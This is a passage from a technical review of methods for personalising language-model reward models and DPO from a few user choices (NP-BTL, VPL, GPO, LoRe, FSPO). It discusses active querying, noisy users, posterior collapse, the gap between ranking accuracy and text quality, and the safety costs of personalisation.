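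where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If half of the plausible users would certainly pick the first response and half the second, the gain is 1 bit, the most that one choice can provide. If every plausible user is indifferent, the gain is 0, even though the predicted probability is 50% in both cases.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues used this approach in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). Their method, VPL, is closely related to NP-BTL but infers a probability distribution over the user's vector. In simulated control tasks, choosing questions by information gain halved the number needed for the same performance. They suggest that this reduction could carry over to language models, but did not test it.

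*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) picks the comparison whose two answers seem about equally likely. It treats preferences that contradict an answer as less likely instead of ruling them out, so it can recover from a mistaken answer. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns from earlier users which preferences tend to go together, then asks a new user directly about the most informative ones, up to a fixed number of questions. *VISTA* (2026) adapts the number of questions to the user. It favours questions that help predict the particular answers it needs, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to give too little information.

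NP-BTL can't use these methods as it stands because it represents each user with a single vector, and Kobalczyk and colleagues leave active question selection to future work. A simple substitute would be to start every new user with the same short list of pairs, the ones that divided the training users most evenly.

### What simulated users leave out

The simulated users never make mistakes, unlike real people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat their choices after three days. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had originally called one response only "slightly better" that the researchers excluded those choices from their tests of reward models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people, where someone had scored the same response to the same prompt differently. It classified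 only one of these cases, or 2%, as reflecting a genuine preference that had not yet settled. This suggests that much of this inconsistency is noise, but it doesn't show how common the inconsistency is, since the analysis started from inconsistent ratings.

Mistakes greatly increase the number of choices a system needs. If a user answers each pair wrongly 25% of the time, independently of the others, a system that sees one conflicting pair will infer the wrong type 25% of the time, whereas it would make no errors if the user made none. With nine conflicting pairs, the error rate falls to 4.9%. If 25% of pairs are conflicting, a user would have to judge about 36 random pairs to supply nine. Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with 25% of users' answers flipped and found that it still outperformed reward models that don't distinguish between users, and that longer contexts helped. Kobalczyk and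 colleagues did not test NP-BTL with flipped answers.

The test users also belong to the same types as the training users, or have weights from the same range. The experiments therefore show that NP-BTL can recognise a familiar kind of preference on new texts, but not how it handles a user who cares about a quality that played no part in training.

None of the comparisons includes another method that adapts to individuals, such as VPL or a language model with the user's choices in its prompt. Beating a model that scores 50% by design shows that the context pairs help, but not that a neural process is the best way to use them.

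The bigger problem for NP-DPO is that the experiments measure implicit reward accuracy, which is the share of test pairs in which the user's preferred response has the higher implicit reward. This doesn't directly measure the quality of the text that the model writes. For example, training could make the preferred response $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times less likely than under the reference model, and the rejected response $e^{30}$ times less likely. With $\beta = 0.05$, their implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.5, so the pair counts as correct even though the model has become far less likely to write the preferred response.

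### When users write their own prompts

In the UltraFeedback experiments, both types of user judge pairs from the same pool. Real users usually write their own prompts, so a confounder, a hidden factor such as medical expertise, can affect both their questions and their choices. This can lead a reward model to associate a preference with a topic and predict poorly when the user asks about something else.

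Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on a version of the HH-RLHF dataset in which every pair has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They simulated users with one goal or the other and varied how often a user's prompts came from the matching half of the dataset. At 50%, the prompts are unrelated to the user's goal. At 100%, users who care about harmlessness see only prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and users who care about helpfulness see only requests for help.

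They trained three reward models, all of which were given the user's goal. The basic model takes the goal as an extra input. The second has a shared network that represents the text and a separate output for each goal. The third adds an adversary, a small network trained to predict the goal from the shared representation. Training adjusts the representation to make this prediction fail, so that it discards clues about the type of prompt while keeping whatever predicts the choice. The table gives the models' accuracy on mismatched prompts, which come from the half of the dataset that doesn't fit the user's goal.

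| Matching prompts in training | Basic | Separate outputs | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary helps most when the link between goals and prompts is strong but imperfect. When the link is 100%, all three models fall below 55% accuracy on mismatched prompts and the adversary no longer helps, because the training data contain no examples of how a user judges the other kind of prompt. An ordinary test on matching prompts would miss the problem, because the basic model's accuracy on those prompts rose from 60.9% to 64.1% as its accuracy on mismatched prompts fell.

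The remedy also requires knowing each user's goal during training, which is what NP-BTL has to infer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their goals from background information. They did not test NP-BTL, but its encoder takes the prompts as input along with the responses, so it could learn to recognise users by what they ask about. Developers could guard against this by assigning some prompts at random during data collection, then checking accuracy separately on prompts unlike those each user normally writes.

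### Which users the training data need

Varied pairs and random prompts help little if the users are too alike. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) models each user's reward as a weighted sum of response features that the system must learn. Kang proves that users' weights must vary enough to reveal every combination of features that could change which response is best for someone. Weights that span all the features are sufficient. If every user weighted helpfulness and honesty in the same proportion, for example, the system could learn only that blend from their choices, not the two qualities separately.

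Kang measures regret, the reward a user loses when the system recommends its own top choice instead of the user's true favourite. If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even if it never experiments deliberately. If the condition fails, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions for every learner in a broad class. This growth is slow, since the logarithm only doubles between a thousand interactions and a million. The condition is probably more useful as a guide to recruiting users than as a warning that learning will fail without it.

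The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of users, rewards that are linear in the features, and a clear best response for each user and prompt. It doesn't apply directly to NP-BTL, because NP-BTL's decoder is nonlinear. Kang's evidence also comes only from simulations. In the main one, ten users made 400,000 choices in total, about 40,000 each, and regret levelled off after an early learning phase. This shows that a system can learn what matters to a population it serves repeatedly, but not how well it would serve a new user after ten choices.

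## How the method compares with other ways to personalise a language model

Methods for personalising a language model differ in what information they collect from users, how they represent preferences and how they change the output to match. NP-BTL and NP-DPO compress a user's choices into one vector. Other methods have users state their priorities directly, fit a few weights to their choices, or put the choices in the prompt.

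### The main alternatives

The most direct approach is to ask users how much weight they give each item on a fixed list of objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty. Rewarded Soups, as *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* describes it, fine-tunes one language model for each objective and then averages the models' parameters according to those weights. If a user puts 70% of the weight on helpfulness and 30% on honesty, each parameter is 0.7 times its value in the helpful model plus 0.3 times its value in the honest one. Users can see and correct their weights, and the system doesn't have to infer them. But the builder needs labelled data and a separate fine-tuned model for every objective, and users can't ask for anything that isn't on the list.

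Other methods learn the objectives from people's choices. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested several of these, including LoRe and PReF. Both learn a set of reward features that all users share, and a set of weights for each user. If $\phi_k(y)$ is a response's score on feature $k$ and $w_k$ is the user's weight on that feature, the reward is

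$$r(y; w) = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(y)$$

LoRe also requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose one response scores 0.9 and 0.4 on two features, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. A user prefers the first response if their weight on the first feature is above 3/7, or about 0.43, so a single choice narrows down the weights. Once the features are known, fitting the weights to a new user's choices is a small logistic regression. NP-BTL avoids this fitting step and doesn't restrict a user's preferences to weighted sums of a few features. However, LoRe's short list of weights is easier to inspect than NP-BTL's vector of 256 numbers. PAL, which Rezk and colleagues also tested, represents each user as a mix of learned prototypes, or typical users.

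Group preference optimisation (GPO) is closer to NP-BTL. It trains a transformer across many users to predict preferences from the embeddings of a few example choices. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPO on simulated users who were not in the training data. With 30 to 300 choices from a new user, it came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on about 100,000 choices from that user alone. This supports the central idea behind NP-BTL, that a model can learn from many users how to infer a new user's preferences. However, 30 choices is three times as many as NP-BTL uses, and GPO did poorly on another dataset, P-SOUPS, in which users disagree about almost every pair.

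The simplest way to use a person's choices is to put them in the prompt as text. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model to make better use of choices given this way.

| Method | What the user supplies | How the system represents the user | How the system changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Weights on fixed objectives | The same weights | Averages several language models |
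| LoRe, PReF | Choices | Weights on shared features | Scores responses |
| PAL | Choices | A mix of prototypes | Scores responses |
| VPL | Choices | A distribution over vectors | Scores responses |
| GPO | Choices | Embeddings of the choices | Scores responses |
| NP-BTL | Choices | One vector | Scores responses |
| NP-DPO | Choices | One vector | Rescales features in the language model |
| FSPO | Choices | The choices as text | Adds the choices to the prompt |

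### VPL, the closest relative

VPL's encoder reads a user's context pairs and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of the user's vector. These define a normal distribution $q(z \mid C)$ over the vectors that might describe the user. Training draws a vector $z$ from this distribution and uses it to score the user's target pairs. The loss for one user is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\Big(-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(y_w; z) - r(y_l; z)\big)\Big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

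where the sum runs over the target pairs. The first term is the usual BTL loss, averaged over plausible vectors. The second is a penalty for moving the distribution away from $p(z)$, a starting distribution that is the same for everyone, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. If $p(z)$ is a standard normal, an entry with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a KL divergence of about 0.82 nats. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a divergence of zero, but it carries no information about the user. The penalty therefore discourages the encoder from storing more about each user than it needs.

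Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UltraFeedback with simulated users much like those in the NP-BTL experiments. With two types of user and only pairs on which they disagreed, VPL built on Llama-2-7B was 76.4% accurate and an ordinary reward model was 47.2% accurate. With four types of user and a smaller model, GPT-2, VPL scored 61.5% and the ordinary model 53.5%. When every user wanted honesty, both approaches scored about 77%, so modelling differences between users did not reduce accuracy when all users had the same preference.

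The VPL paper also reports that VPL's rewards had very different scales for different users. This makes it hard to train one policy for everybody, because users with large rewards dominate the training. The paper's solution is to replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in a comparison set. This probability always lies between 0 and 1. NP-BTL could have the same problem if a builder used its rewards to train a shared policy, but the scale doesn't matter if the system only ranks responses for one user at a time.

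Kobalczyk and colleagues say that their approach can be seen as a generalisation of VPL, which they describe as using a fixed number of context pairs. That description is too narrow, because VPL's encoder applies self-attention to a set of pairs, and the number of pairs varied from two to eight in the experiment with four types of user. The claim to generalise VPL is more defensible for neural processes as a family, since some versions infer a distribution over vectors as VPL does. But NP-BTL as built is closer to a special case of VPL, because it uses a single vector instead of a distribution and has no KL penalty. VPL doesn't always use the penalty either, since Poddar and colleagues set its weight to zero in their UltraFeedback experiments.

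Kobalczyk and colleagues clearly add NP-DPO, which skips the reward model. Poddar and colleagues suggest that their approach would also work with such methods, but their language experiments train only reward models. Kobalczyk and colleagues also include cases with no context pairs in training and test a continuous range of preferences.

### When the reward model ignores the user

A model that receives a user's vector may not learn to use it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often undergoes posterior collapse, in which the encoder produces nearly the same distribution for every user and the reward model does not use it. When they trained VPL with Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback data with four types of user, it scored 57.03%, about the same as an ordinary BTL model (57.07%). Their corrected version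 of VPL scored 61.56%.

Kim and Kim think collapse starts because the encoder has to compress ambiguous choices about complicated texts. Its vectors are unreliable early in training, so the reward model learns to ignore them. The reward model can still predict many choices without knowing the user, because its input includes the full prompt and response. The KL penalty then worsens the collapse, since the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by discarding whatever information is left.

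NP-BTL has no KL penalty, so nothing in its loss rewards an uninformative vector. But its decoder also reads every response in full and could still learn only the average user's preferences. Kim and Kim's results suggest that this is a real risk. With four types of user, VPL collapsed at all three penalty weights they tried, the smallest being $3 \times 10^{-7}$. If all 1,024 entries of the vector had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the penalty at that weight would add only about 0.00025 to the loss, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. It seems unlikely that such a small penalty alone caused the collapse.

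Kim and Kim did not test NP-BTL, and it did not collapse in the 2024 experiments, where the two types of user formed separate clusters. But every pair in the main experiment was conflicting, so a decoder that ignored the vector would have been right only half the time. Collapse is more likely when users agree about most pairs, because ignoring the vector then reduces accuracy only slightly.

This difference in the data also means that Kim and Kim's scores can't be compared with those of Kobalczyk and colleagues. In Kim and Kim's version with two types, an ordinary reward model, which doesn't personalise, scored 62.25%. That is well above 50%, so their pairs can't all conflict. A score of 62% could therefore mean no personalisation on Kim and Kim's data but excellent personalisation on Kobalczyk and colleagues' data.

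The repair invents an opposite for each user by swapping the winner and loser in every context pair. An extra loss term trains the encoder to give the user and their opposite distributions with the same spread but means of opposite sign. Kim and Kim combine this with a normalising flow, a series of reversible transformations that allows the distribution to be more complicated than a normal curve. On four types of user with the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the extra loss term alone gave 57.18%, the flow alone 59.10% and the two together 62.14%. A third component, which scales and shifts features as FiLM does, gave 56.95% alone and did not prevent collapse. NP-DPO also relies on FiLM, so nothing in its design obviously protects it from collapse.

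A builder can check for collapse by giving the model another user's context pairs. If accuracy on the original user's choices barely changes, the model isn't using the context. This is a better check than comparing users' vectors. In one of Kim and Kim's settings with two types of user, 88% of the entries in VPL's vector varied between users, yet VPL was only 0.12 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary model.

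### Better ranking may not produce better responses

A reward model that predicts a user's choices well may still be a poor guide for generating text. Rezk and colleagues tested six personalisation methods on three datasets, using reward-guided decoding to generate the text. At each step, the system takes the language model's most likely next tokens, adds a multiple of the reward to each token's log probability, and picks the token with the highest total. This avoids training a separate language model for every user.

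They first asked whether the methods with the most accurate reward models also ranked responses best when the reward was combined with the language model's probabilities. They measured the agreement between the two rankings of methods with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On TL;DR, a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, $\tau$ was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. On PRISM it was between 0.17 and 0.29. These estimates are rough because they compare fewer than ten methods, but on this evidence a builder has little reason to choose a method by its reward accuracy.

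The one clear success was on TL;DR, where LoRe's guided model ranked about 81% of pairs correctly, compared with 62–65% for the language models without guidance. The training users in that dataset had made about 2,100 choices each, far more than most systems are likely to get from a user.

PRISM is more realistic, with about 22 choices for each of 1,232 training users. On this dataset, a reward model with no personalisation was the most accurate, at 77.94%, while the best personalised method, PReF, scored 74.34%. These figures come from only one test pair per user. On the full test set the gap was smaller, 64.51% to 62.73%, but the model without personalisation was still more accurate. With so few choices from each person, the benefit of modelling individual differences may not outweigh the difficulty of learning them.

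Rezk and colleagues then tested the writing itself. Their Pref-LaMP dataset asks a model to write a title for a researcher's abstract and compares the result with the researcher's own title. The measure is ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in words from 0 to 100. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, the results were:

- 45.46 with no personalisation
- 45.97 with the best reward-guided method, LoRe
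- 48.90 with relevant examples of the user's past preferences in the prompt

Prompting was better only with larger models. At 0.5 billion parameters, it scored 39.95 and LoRe scored 41.40. Dong and colleagues also found that retrieved examples worked badly with Llama-2-7B, an older model, which predicted preferences little better than chance. Prompting should therefore become more attractive as language models improve. But Pref-LaMP may favour prompting, because the preferred titles in the examples are the user's own writing. NP-BTL's context pairs contain responses that the user chose but didn't write, so they probably reveal less about how the user would write.

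These results mean that high accuracy on held-out choices is not enough to justify using NP-BTL. A builder should compare the responses users would see from NP-BTL, from an ordinary reward model, and from a model given the same choices in its prompt. NP-BTL's own scores should not be used to evaluate responses it helped select. In the Pref-LaMP tests, the ordinary reward model scored 99.9% of the titles it had guided above the unguided ones, although the guided titles were barely closer to the real titles.

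NP-BTL may do better at choosing among complete responses, because this is much closer to the task it was trained on. Rezk and colleagues did not test this approach, which they consider too slow for personalised writing.

The findings apply less directly to NP-DPO, which changes the language model itself rather than guiding it with a reward model. But Rezk and colleagues also tested P-DPO, another personalised form of DPO. With the smallest language model, P-DPO ranked 77.57% of pairs correctly, more than any of the personalised reward methods, yet the titles it generated scored only 40.65 on ROUGE-1, compared with 40.32 without personalisation. NP-DPO could likewise rank pairs accurately without generating much better personalised text.

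### Evidence from real users and newer benchmarks

FSPO provides more direct evidence that a few choices can improve what a model writes. During training, the language model reads several of a user's choices and learns to favour the response that user preferred for a new question. Optionally, the model first writes a description of the user based on those choices, then uses it to answer. A user could read and correct this description, unlike the vector in NP-DPO.

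Singh and colleagues trained FSPO on more than a million synthetic preferences. They varied the responses by asking a model for different viewpoints on each question, and added details to a simulated user's description when it was too vague to determine which response that user would prefer. In a controlled study of open-ended questions, real people preferred FSPO's responses to those of unpersonalised models 70% of the time. Personalisation learned from simulated users can therefore carry over to real ones. Kobalczyk and colleagues did not test whether their method does this. The study doesn't show that FSPO is better than NP-DPO, or than a strong model given the same choices in its prompt.

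FSPO needs no separate encoder, but its prompts are long. Ten pairs of 300-token responses add 6,000 tokens to the prompt, whereas NP-DPO reuses a stored vector. This matters most for a service that answers many short questions from each user.

Personalised reward models still have a lot of room to improve. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests them on pairs of good responses, only one of which meets the user's particular needs. Human annotators gave both kinds of response average scores above 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On meeting personal needs, the preferred responses averaged at least 4.8 and the rejected ones less than 1.5. Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which received no information about the user, had the highest accuracy of any reward model in any of the three subject areas, at 75.94%, though newer models may do better.

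Among reward models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, VPL and GPO beat an ordinary BTL model by 6 to 10 percentage points on questions about lifestyle and society, but did slightly worse than it on questions about the arts. PAL stayed close to 50% throughout. These results may understate what the methods can do, because they normally learn from several questions per user, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt them to a dataset with only one.

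Ma and colleagues also report that scores on their benchmark predict the quality of a system's responses better than scores on earlier personalised benchmarks do. They tested this by picking the best of several responses and by training a language model with reinforcement learning. So the weak relationship that Rezk and colleagues found may be partly due to the test pairs and reward-guided decoding they used. NP-BTL has no published result on either benchmark.

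### Costs to safety and to minority users

Fitting a model to one person's preferences can make it less accurate in other areas. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model trained for safety and reasoning, then fine-tuned separate copies on individual users' choices. Accuracy on standard safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. It fell substantially with the two synthetic datasets, where users often disagreed, but stayed largely stable with TL;DR, where they mostly agreed. The tests measured how reward models ranked responses, not how much more harmful text generated using those models would be. NP-BTL and NP-DPO share most of their weights between users, which might reduce the damage, but Kobalczyk and colleagues did not measure safety.

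Dong and colleagues call for balancing the benefits and risks, but don't test a remedy. Poddar and colleagues suggest letting the system's designer list topics on which the model should not personalise its answers. Another option with NP-BTL would be to use a shared safety model to remove unsafe responses, then rank the rest by the user's preferences. This would stop a user's inferred preferences from outweighing the safety check, though the protection would still depend on how well the safety model identified unsafe responses.

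Personalisation can also help people with unusual preferences, but training one model on many users together may weaken this benefit. One of the eight simulated users in Dong and colleagues' tests agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The ordinary reward model did poorly for this user, while one trained only on the user's own choices did well. A personalised model that also learned from the other users had the best average accuracy but only partly succeeded for this one. NP-BTL also learns from all users together, and its tests with separate types of user made each type equally common. It would therefore be worth testing it with a rare type of user and reporting that group's accuracy separately.
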